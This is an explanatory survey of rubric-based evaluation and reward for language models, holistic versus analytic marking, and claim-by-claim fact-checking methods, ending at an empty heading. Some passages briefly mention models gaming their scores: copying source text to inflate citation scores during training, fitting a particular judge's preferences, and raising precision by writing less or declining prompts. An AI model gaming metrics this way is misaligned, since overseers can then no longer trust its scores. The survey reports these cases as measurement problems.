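*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 AI research papers without using the original code. Each paper has a rubric structured as a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This is divided into the individual contributions, then the experiments for each one, and so on down to requirements that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, each marked pass or fail.

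Every requirement has a weight relative to the others on the same branch, and each score above the lowest level is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, if a contribution has two experiments below it, one with weight 3 and score 0.5 and the other with weight 1 and score 1, the contribution scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625.

In a tree-structured rubric, the author can divide an experiment into more requirements without increasing its share of the total. If a flat rubric weights every criterion equally, an experiment with ten criteria counts five times as much as an equally important one with two.

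Each final requirement checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. An agent that doesn't reproduce a result can still get partial credit from the first two kinds. In a 36-hour run, OpenAI's o1 scored 42.4% on code, 7.4% on execution and 1.4% on results. The best human attempts at three of the papers scored 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9%. Anyone who sees only the total could therefore mistake a lot of plausible code for a partly successful reproduction. These scores date from early 2025 and don't show what current agents can do.

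Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the original authors. Grading one attempt by hand could take tens of hours, while grading it with a model judge cost about $66.

### Training with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on questions in medicine and science. Training had four steps:

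1. *Writing criteria.* A larger model read each question and a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. *Judging samples.* Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them using the criteria.
3. *Combining verdicts.* In one version, a program added up the weights of the criteria that an answer met and divided by the total. In another, the judge gave an overall score from 1 to 10 with the list in view.
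4. *Updating the model.* As in the training of DeepSeek-R1, answers that scored above the average for their question became more likely, and those below it less likely.

The program phrased pitfalls as things to avoid and gave them positive weights. In the warfarin example, "does not recommend a double dose" would be worth 8 points, and the same answer would score 10/26 = 0.38 instead of 0.11. This does not change the advantages in step 4, because every answer to the question gains 8 points before the division and the differences between answers keep the same proportions. It does matter when someone averages scores over many questions.

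The main baseline was a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini judged the HealthBench answers in both training and the final test, so the model may partly have learned what that particular judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't have this problem because each question has a known answer.

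The best method used a single overall score. Adding up separate verdicts gives developers more control, but Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. A general rubric, with the same criteria for every question, did worse because it missed what individual questions required.

A second experiment trained on some HealthBench questions and tested on others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
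|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those based on reference answers, even though physicians also wrote the test's criteria. This suggests that a developer with good reference answers may not need experts to write the criteria.

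The choice of weights seemed to matter less than the range of criteria. In a related comparison, training with only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for all the criteria. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at writing pitfall criteria because this requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

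### Checklists compared with reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the same small model to follow instructions, using 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each instruction, a larger model read several answers of varying quality, wrote a checklist of ways an answer could fail, and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100.

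The model in training then wrote two answers to each instruction. A judge scored every checklist item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item, such as whether the answer contained a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score.

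They also trained the model using preferences from the same judge without a checklist and from reward models, including Skywork, which was among the highest-ranked at the time. InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general requests.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
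| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five of the study's benchmarks, one of which is not shown here. But the paper's title is too strong for general requests, because Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Checklists helped most clearly on requests with several requirements. On FollowBench, the largest gain, from 60.0 to 66.4, was on requests that limited what the answer should cover, such as asking for the effect of economic data on interest rates and also the influence of inflation.

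Skywork was better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer, even though it was less reliable for training. The difference was largest for safety, where Skywork scored 93.0 and the checklists scored 71.4. The researchers therefore don't offer checklists as a replacement for safety training.

### What the criteria rest on

When a model writes the criteria, it needs some information about what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150, and the rubric lists that recommendation as an essential criterion. A doctor who recommended a different dose for good reasons would lose those points.

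A reference answer may also support only part of the rubric. One question asked whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer was a single sentence saying ethanol. Only one of the seven criteria the model wrote came directly from that sentence. Another required an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, copying what is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers" from the question.

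Search results can provide facts that the model writing the criteria doesn't know. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to research questions online and write long answers with citations. In a short comparison, the starting model averaged 54.7 over four benchmarks. Training with a general rubric raised the average to 54.8, criteria written without a search to 55.6, and criteria based on search results to 56.7. Nearly all the improvement was on a test about scientific literature, which was also the subject of the training questions.

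Comparing several answers can reveal faults that the instruction alone doesn't suggest. Viswanathan and colleagues also had a model write checklists from the instruction alone. The checklists based on sample answers led to better training results on two of three benchmarks and almost the same result on the third. But a comparison can easily miss a fault that all the answers share. If every sample answer about a drug fails to mention that it is unsafe in pregnancy, the differences between the answers won't reveal the omission.

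### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful once every answer meets its criteria. Shao and colleagues therefore began with criteria based on a search and added new ones throughout training. At each step, a model used all the current answers to a question to generate positive criteria for newly found strengths and negative ones for faults. A negative criterion could, for example, penalize text copied word for word from sources to raise the citation score.

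The researchers removed criteria on which every answer scored the same, and kept a limited number of those on which scores varied most. Criteria with identical scores provide no training signal, but this method may discard important criteria, such as one that no answer meets yet.

The full training raised the model's average from 53.9 to 65.6, and its HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. The changing criteria contributed only a small part of this gain, since the average was at most 2 points lower without them. OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 64.9 and cost about $1.80 per question on one benchmark, while the trained model cost less than a cent.

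By 2026, researchers were testing whether this training requires a stronger model as judge. In the conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues used the small model, as it was before training, to write criteria and judge answers. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the criteria and judged the answers. A model may recognize a good answer that it couldn't have written, particularly when it can compare several. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also aims to use this difference between judging and writing. Chen and colleagues describe a further stage in which agents generate and revise their own standards as they learn.

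When the criteria change during training, the training score no longer measures progress. An answer that scores 0.6 late in training may be better or worse than one that scored 0.6 at the start, because it had to meet different criteria. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results. Developers need a separate test with fixed criteria, and someone has to decide what to include in it.

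### How much judgment remains

Like a formal specification, a rubric lets people make many of their judgments in advance, but most rubrics still need a judge for every answer. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that people may interpret vague criteria differently, or ignore them and rely on a general impression.

How well a judge agrees with human experts depends on the kind of criterion. Starace and colleagues compared a judge based on o3-mini with human experts on five attempts to reproduce papers. The F1 score was 0.94 for whether results matched, 0.82 for whether code had run, and 0.72 for whether the code was correct. The judge can check a result against the paper, but checking code requires working out what the code does. The agents earned most of their points for code, so their scores depended mainly on the judge's least reliable verdicts.

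A detailed rubric can reduce how much the judge needs to know. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with judges of different sizes. The models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 on HealthBench with rubrics, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 without them. The gain was largest with the smallest judge. Rubrics help less when a criterion is difficult to judge. When Viswanathan and colleagues averaged fewer than 25 scores per item, results on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a judge that consistently misunderstands the criterion.

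The criterion "explains the risk clearly" is hard to judge because an explanation can be clear to a nurse and confusing to a patient. A developer could replace it with "names the risk", "says how likely it is" and "defines every medical term". Judges would probably agree more often on these, but a patient might still not understand an answer that met all three. The developer could test this by asking patients to explain the risk in their own words, though somebody would have to judge their explanations.

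Programs can completely replace judgment for some criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which agents work with electronic health records. Programs check whether the agent made the right changes to the record, and a rubric is used only for its reasoning and documentation, which can't be checked that way. The agent must pass both.

A program can also be too easy to satisfy. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, and one answer mixed a few Spanish words with meaningless text in other languages. The program that checked the language gave it 100 out of 100, as did the judge without a checklist. The same judge gave it 0 when using the checklist, which also covered the translation's accuracy and completeness.

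## What a list of criteria leaves out of a whole judgment

In the translation example, a checklist helped a judge notice nonsense that it had otherwise missed. A list can also hide something that any reader of the whole work would notice. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes university teachers who consider some student work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, and other work mediocre although it does well on all of them.

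### Why the parts may not add up

The argument against scoring work item by item is that quality depends partly on how a work's features combine. A fixed list scores each feature separately, so some differences in quality never affect the score.

The philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. He was writing about ethics, but the idea also applies to essays. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, "makes an original claim" and "supports its claims with evidence". A teacher prefers original essays to cautious ones when they have good evidence, but prefers cautious essays when they have none. No pair of weights can reproduce both preferences, because originality would have to add points in the first case and subtract them in the second.

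The rubric's author could subtract points for originality and add a third criterion that gives back more points than were lost when the claim has good evidence. But the number of combinations grows quickly as criteria are added. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and the author would have to know in advance which of these 57 combinations matter.

A list also leaves out individual features of the work. Sadler collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12. Some features may be impossible to put into words, so that people learn to recognize them only through experience.

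Under a strict test that Sadler proposes, a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create either an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion or a work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality. Searching for the first kind of work corresponds to testing whether a specification is too strict, and searching for the second to testing whether it is too weak. Lists for some technical tasks might pass. If students have to design a method for solving a class of problems, for example, its quality may depend only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

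Sadler's examples come from conversations with colleagues and don't show how often the problem occurs. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, object that several critics rely on anecdotes and personal experience. The argument about originality and evidence doesn't depend on anecdotes, but it proves only that a weighted list can misjudge an essay. If such misjudgments are rare, a teacher might reasonably accept them in return for more consistent marks.

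### The case for a formula

Adding up separate scores has a good record in prediction. Psychologists, including Paul Meehl in 1954, have compared formulas with expert judgment. Sadler doubts that this research applies to grading, but acknowledges that formulas matched or beat experts in some settings but consistently did worse in others. In some studies, researchers replaced carefully calculated weights with equal or even random ones and lost little accuracy.

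Weights often matter little because the pieces of information, or cues, tend to rise and fall together. Suppose three cues each have a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. One formula gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1, and another adds them up unweighted. The two totals have variances of 25 and 6 and a covariance of 12, so their correlation is 12/√(25 × 6) = 0.98, and the two formulas will rank most cases the same way. This may help explain why Gunjal and colleagues could remove the importance labels from their training rubrics without harm.

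A formula also gives the same result for the same information, but people often don't. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes a 1930 study in which 61 teachers marked the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart. On most assignments, only about a quarter of the teachers gave the same mark both times. Teachers also disagree with one another. In a 1912 study, 142 teachers marked two English papers on a 100-point scale, and their marks ranged from 60 to 97 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other. Almost a century later, teachers with special training in assessing writing gave marks from 50 to 93 for a single task.

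Sadler accepts that whole judgments have serious faults. Markers get tired, become stricter or more lenient as they go on, and judge an average essay more harshly after reading several excellent ones. Their knowledge of a student can also influence them. So a teacher may notice how an essay's parts combine and still give it a less accurate mark than a formula would. These faults probably affect judgments on single criteria too, so a rubric doesn't remove them all.

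### When there is no outcome to predict

Prediction studies can settle such questions because they compare judgments with outcomes. For example, a doctor and a formula might each predict which patients will return to the hospital within a month, and researchers can then count the errors each made. If the doctor's overall impression included something important that the formula left out, the doctor's predictions should be more accurate.

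No later event reveals an essay's true grade. If the formula gives it 67 and a teacher gives it 75, no record will show whether the teacher was inconsistent or noticed a strength that the list omits. In Sadler's view, this is one reason the prediction research offers little guidance for grading. Another is that the formula's author chooses the criteria and weights at their own discretion, whereas prediction researchers can calculate weights from data.

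Researchers could use the average judgment of a panel of teachers as the standard. This might show that a formula agrees with the panel more closely than a single teacher does. But it could not show that the formula is better than the panel, because any disagreement would count as the formula's error.

Part of what some writing is meant to achieve can be measured, though nobody has such a measure for a philosophy essay. A hospital that sends patients instructions for taking a drug can record how many take it correctly, then test whether a rubric or a doctor's general impression better predicts which instructions work. The research on formulas applies directly to this case, and without such a test the hospital would have little reason to trust the doctor's impression.

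### Agreement and validity in marking

Education researchers call criterion-by-criterion scoring *analytic* marking and a single overall judgment *holistic* marking. They use *reliability* to mean how well markers agree, and *validity* to mean whether marks reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. Marking can be reliable without being valid, since markers can agree perfectly about features that have little to do with quality.

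Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement. According to Jönsson and Balan, a 2007 review of rubric research by Jonsson and Svingby found that most assessments fell below the threshold for acceptable reliability. A 2014 review was more favorable, provided that criteria are clear and focused and markers are adequately trained. *A review of rubric use in higher education* reports that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in a relatively similar way, but recommends that researchers pay more attention to validity.

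Direct comparisons suggest that dividing the judgment increases agreement. Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to two groups, which graded the same four students. Each student had written four texts in English as a foreign language. One group graded the texts as they arrived over a semester and used those grades to decide a final one. The other group received all the texts at once and gave only a final grade. Agreement was 66% in the first group and 46% in the second.

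The first group divided its judgment by assignment rather than by criterion, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about rubrics. Both groups ranked the students very consistently, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.94, so the teachers must have disagreed mostly about where one grade ends and the next begins. The two groups also gave similar reasons for their grades, which suggests that the extra agreement didn't come from ignoring part of the students' work, though the sample was only four students.

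*A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* covers 325 student manuscripts from medical research education. Two markers' scores differed by an average of 6.63 points with holistic rubrics and 3.46 with analytic ones. But the holistic marks came from 2016 to 2018 and the analytic marks from 2019 to 2021, and the average difference between markers was already shrinking under holistic rubrics. It fell from 8.04 in 2016 to 5.60 in 2018, then to 5.04 in the first analytic year. Some of the improvement may therefore have had other causes, such as more experienced markers.

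Two markers can also agree on a total while disagreeing on individual criteria. If one gives an essay 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three criteria and the other gives it 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, both averages are 0.6, but the student gets opposite advice. Sadler reports that markers often agree on a grade while differing substantially on the criteria. Some markers choose the total first and then distribute points to match it, so the completed rubric records a holistic judgment even though it looks analytic.

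Holistic marks can also hide differences in what each marker cares about. In *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability*, a study of how assessors score students' practical skills, one assessor's overall scores correlated at 0.83 with the scores for communication but only 0.15 with those for professionalism. The pattern varied between assessors, even among the most experienced. A rubric with fixed weights at least makes its priorities visible and applies the same ones to every student.

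### Choosing how to combine scores

Even if everyone agrees on the criteria and the scores, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose two essays have these scores for style, evidence and relevance to the question:

| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Evidence | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.65 |
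| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one very low score reduces it sharply. Essay A has the higher average and maximum, while Essay B has the higher geometric mean and minimum.

The average lets a strength make up for any weakness, which seems wrong here. Sadler argues that when a student barely addresses the task, the teacher shouldn't give credit for polish. A *conjunctive* rule prevents such compensation by requiring a minimum score on every criterion. But if the 0.20 were for spelling instead of relevance, many teachers would prefer A. A *disjunctive* rule requires a high score on only one criterion, which might suit a prize for the most original idea.

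Small changes to the weights or the scale can also change which one has the higher average. B wins if relevance counts for just over 1.11 times as much as each other criterion. B also wins with equal weights if the scale assigns 0.10 instead of 0.20 to "barely relevant", since A's average then falls to 0.63. Few people could explain why "barely relevant" should be worth exactly 0.20.

Choosing a rule is therefore itself a judgment about quality. Sadler suspects that experienced markers use different rules for different grades without realizing it.

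### Criteria that people discover by grading

The discussion so far assumes that the author of a rubric knows what to look for. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people often work this out only while grading. They studied nine professionals who use language models in their work. Most evaluated how well a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, usually starting from GPT-4's suggestions, and graded some outputs as good or bad. Software then searched for automatic checks that matched their grades.

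Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and sometimes kept the hashtag, and had to reconsider what the hashtag rule meant. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

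Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria in order to grade, but grading also helps them decide on those criteria. Criteria drift differs from the drift defined at the start because people change the surrogate themselves, which may bring it closer to the target. The hashtag question revealed a real ambiguity. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to assess, because the original rule may have been too strict or the participants may have lowered their standard to fit what the model produced.

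The paper concludes that nobody can determine criteria completely before judging outputs. A study of nine people doing one short exercise can't establish that for every task, and it isn't true of tasks like sorting a list of numbers, where anyone can state the criteria in advance. For tasks that depend on judgment, though, the study is a good reason to test a draft rubric on real outputs before finalizing it. One participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. An evaluator who changes a criterion also has to regrade the earlier outputs. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades.

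Teachers and evaluators have good reasons to fix a rubric at some point. Sadler compares criteria announced to students to a contract, so a teacher who discovers an important new criterion while marking can't use it without breaking a promise. A comparison of two AI models is also fair only if both are judged by the same criteria. An evaluator could finish the current round with the old rubric and add the new criterion to the next version. But a trial of the rubric covers only the kinds of answer available at the time. The doctors who wrote HealthBench's criteria couldn't have graded answers from models that didn't exist yet, and a later model may give good advice that no criterion mentions.

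### Replacing detailed rules with principles

Another response to incomplete lists is to write fewer specific rules. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The move away from specific rules is only partial, because OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries and updated its rules for resolving conflicts between instructions.

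OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Sadler similarly argues that a fixed list can't anticipate everything that matters.

Principles are harder to check than rules. A program could enforce a style rule such as "use no more than three headings". The revised Spec describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Someone has to judge whether a reply fits that description, and two judges may reasonably disagree. Outsiders will also find it harder to show that a model has violated the Spec.

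Examples can reduce this disagreement by showing how a principle applies, but only if they include difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Obvious examples don't help judges much either. Two people with different ideas of care will probably agree that a model shouldn't mock someone who is grieving, but they are more likely to disagree about whether it should volunteer that an earlier diagnosis might have saved the person who died.

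## Checking a text claim by claim

To check a text for accuracy, a reviewer can split it into separate statements, or *claims*, and compare each one with a reliable source. Unlike the criteria in a rubric, which someone has to choose in advance, the claims come from the text itself. A sentence is often too large a unit for this. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of the sentences in a set of ChatGPT-written biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

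### One paragraph through six steps

One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England by a language model. A shortened and reworded version reads:

> Mary I ruled England and Ireland from July 1553 until her death. Her parents were Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon. After Henry annulled the marriage, she lost her place in the line of succession. Her half-brother, Edward VI, became king in 1547, and she had to live with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate.

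A fact-checking system first splits the paragraph into claims. The opening sentence contains four: Mary ruled England, she ruled Ireland, her reign began in July 1553, and it ended with her death. The other sentences contain nine more, such as "Her mother was Catherine of Aragon". The text could also be split differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. When they differed, ChatGPT usually produced more.

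Next, the system rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, which researchers call *decontextualization*. For example, "She lost her place in the line of succession" could become "Mary I of England lost her place in the line of succession after Henry VIII annulled his marriage to Catherine of Aragon". The new version specifies "of England" because Mary, Queen of Scots, was Mary I of Scotland. It also gives a time because Parliament restored Mary I of England to the succession before Henry died, so a source about his last years would otherwise seem to contradict the claim.

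The system then discards whatever it can't check. How humiliated Mary felt is a matter of interpretation, so that claim goes and 12 remain.

For each remaining claim, the system looks for evidence in a source such as Wikipedia or on the web. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) writes a Google query, reads the results and refines the query. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) replicates this search with five queries per claim. At that rate, Mary's biography would need 60 queries, although one encyclopedia article could settle most of the claims. *EAVer* (2026) describes an agent trained to avoid such repetition by grouping related claims and storing evidence for reuse.

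A model compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported or not supported. "Not supported" doesn't mean false. Annotators working for Min and colleagues rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't mention the job, although the newspaper's own page did. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns of a separate problem, that systems often reach the correct verdict by citing evidence that doesn't justify it.

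Finally, a program combines the verdicts. The evidence supports all 12 claims about Mary, so the biography scores 12/12. If it had said that Edward became king in 1546, it would have scored 11/12, or 0.92.

### Measuring accuracy and coverage

This share of supported claims is the text's FActScore, and a model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers. The measure assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions fairly well.

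FActScore measures *precision*, the accuracy of what the text includes. Mary's biography gets a perfect score even though it doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its precision by writing less, or by refusing to write about obscure people.

LongFact, a set of prompts from Wei and colleagues that ask for long factual answers, comes with a measure that also rewards coverage, or *recall*. As *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain. Developers instead choose a number, K, of supported facts that they consider enough. For an answer with s supported and u unsupported claims,

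precision P = s/(s + u)

recall R = s/K, or 1 if s is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if s is 0

Suppose an answer has 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1 is 0.70. The result depends heavily on K. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100, which would lower the F1 of the same answer to 0.53.

With K = 64, Mary's biography has a recall of 12/64, or 0.19, and an F1 of 0.32. These scores show that the biography is short, but not whether it leaves out something important. A sentence about how Mary became queen would raise them no more than an equally long one about her clothes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against relevant facts taken from retrieved documents, with each fact weighted by importance. This comes closer to what a reader needs, but a person or model has to judge which facts are important.

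High precision can also make readers overestimate how many texts are free of errors. If a text has 40 claims and each is independently 98% likely to be true, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Real errors aren't independent, since a model that confuses two people may get ten claims wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more than 45% of such texts would have no errors at the same average precision. Readers who need a text to be entirely correct therefore need to know the share of texts without errors as well as the average precision.

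### The first results

Min and colleagues had three systems write about 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system. ChatGPT declined to answer 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%, but FActScore does not account for this difference.

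Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so the researchers also built automatic checkers. For each of the three systems, at least one checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no checker did so for all three. One was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. A checker could also get the score about right while misjudging individual claims. When used as a checker, ChatGPT judged claims more accurately than a smaller model did, but it tended to accept unsupported ones, which made the score too high. The smaller model made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely canceled out.

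Wei and colleagues' SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check answers on many more subjects. Metropolitansky and Larson later adopted SAFE's verification prompt because its verdicts had agreed strongly with human annotators'.

The splitting step has become fairly reliable. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports problems with the splits in 11 of 120 passages checked by hand. Most were minor, though five slightly changed the meaning of the original.

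### The right size for a claim

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" to show why claim size matters. If a system shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that includes the overseas departments will seem to contradict it. If the system keeps the sentence whole and only the year is wrong, the entire claim fails, including the correct population.

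Splitting also has no natural stopping point. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract "California exists". Such trivial claims are nearly always true, so extracting them raises a text's precision without making it more accurate.

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose that a good claim should identify the people, events and circumstances it refers to, and add as little information as possible to do so. In one of their examples, a claim that gives only the name Ann Jansson could match evidence about another person with that name, so it should add "the Swedish footballer". Adding her date of birth and club would identify her even more precisely, but a source that supports the main point might not confirm those details.

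The test used 726 claims about people who share their names with others. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% with the shortest claims and between 73.4% and 76.2% with three methods of adding context. The method designed to meet both conditions reached 74.7%. A simpler prompt did slightly better but often added unnecessary details. In a hand check of 25 claims, 52% from the new method had the right amount of context, compared with 16% from the simpler prompt. No method judged more than 38.8% of the unsupported claims correctly.

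Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. In their example, John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and reject it. They add as much context to the claim as possible, repeat the search, and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the missing context usually did no harm.

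Claimify extracts claims in three stages. It removes uncheckable content, resolves ambiguous wording, and splits what is left into claims. If the surrounding text doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it. On 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99% of its claims followed from the original text. An earlier system, VeriScore, did equally well on that test but captured only 56.1% of the checkable information, compared with 87.6% for Claimify. Extracted claims can therefore be faithful to a text and still leave out much of what could be checked. Because Claimify skips sentences whose ambiguity it can't resolve, it may also miss a clear falsehood in one of them.

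TriQua tries to avoid choosing a single claim size. It stores the population of France as a core statement with two *qualifiers*, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. The system searches for evidence and checks the statement with its qualifiers attached, but scores each part separately, so a wrong year loses one point out of three. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores for all five models that Liu and colleagues tried. VeriScore's correlation was almost as high, so TriQua's main benefit may be showing which part of a claim is wrong.

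### When splitting improves accuracy

Splitting makes each decision easier but creates more opportunities for error. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, express this as a comparison between two products:

accuracy on the whole text × (1 − e)

accuracy on the smaller claims × (1 − E)

Here e is the chance that bad search results spoil the verdict on the whole text, and E is the combined chance of error from splitting the text and searching for every part. Suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. If a weak checker would otherwise judge 60% of whole texts and 75% of small claims correctly, splitting raises its accuracy from 57% to 64%. If a strong checker would otherwise judge 90% and 93% correctly, splitting lowers its accuracy from 86% to 79%, because its gain from the easier claims is too small to make up for the added errors.

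Their experiments mostly fit this pattern. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on supported texts with its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would give 50%. FActScore's method splits texts finely, while VeriScore's extracts fewer claims.

| Checker and text | Whole text | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, single claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
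| MiniCheck, single claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, longer answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, longer answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Fine splitting helped the weakest checker a little but did the most damage to the stronger ones. Its typical faults were redundant fragments and, on short texts, ambiguity, whereas VeriScore's method tended to drop context. Having a model review the fine split for such faults and revise it undid some of the damage, raising GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the longer answers from 57.9% to 67.0%. In a separate test on texts of one to nine sentences, results were best when there were no more claims than sentences.

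Other studies also disagree about whether splitting claims helps. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites earlier work in which splitting complex claims into questions improved accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and cost two to four times as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Splitting helped when each small claim came with evidence chosen for it, but reusing the same evidence for every part could make results worse.

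Stronger models haven't removed the problem. Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with their evidence. With the largest model they report for this test, checking each claim whole gave an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, which checks a claim's parts. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. TriQua was too strict because it rejected a claim if any part failed, although some of its apparent errors came from faulty labels in the test.

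A good model should usually check a short claim as a whole when the evidence is at hand. However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model may accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them. The case for splitting is stronger for a long report, because an editor needs to know which statements to correct.

### How true claims can mislead

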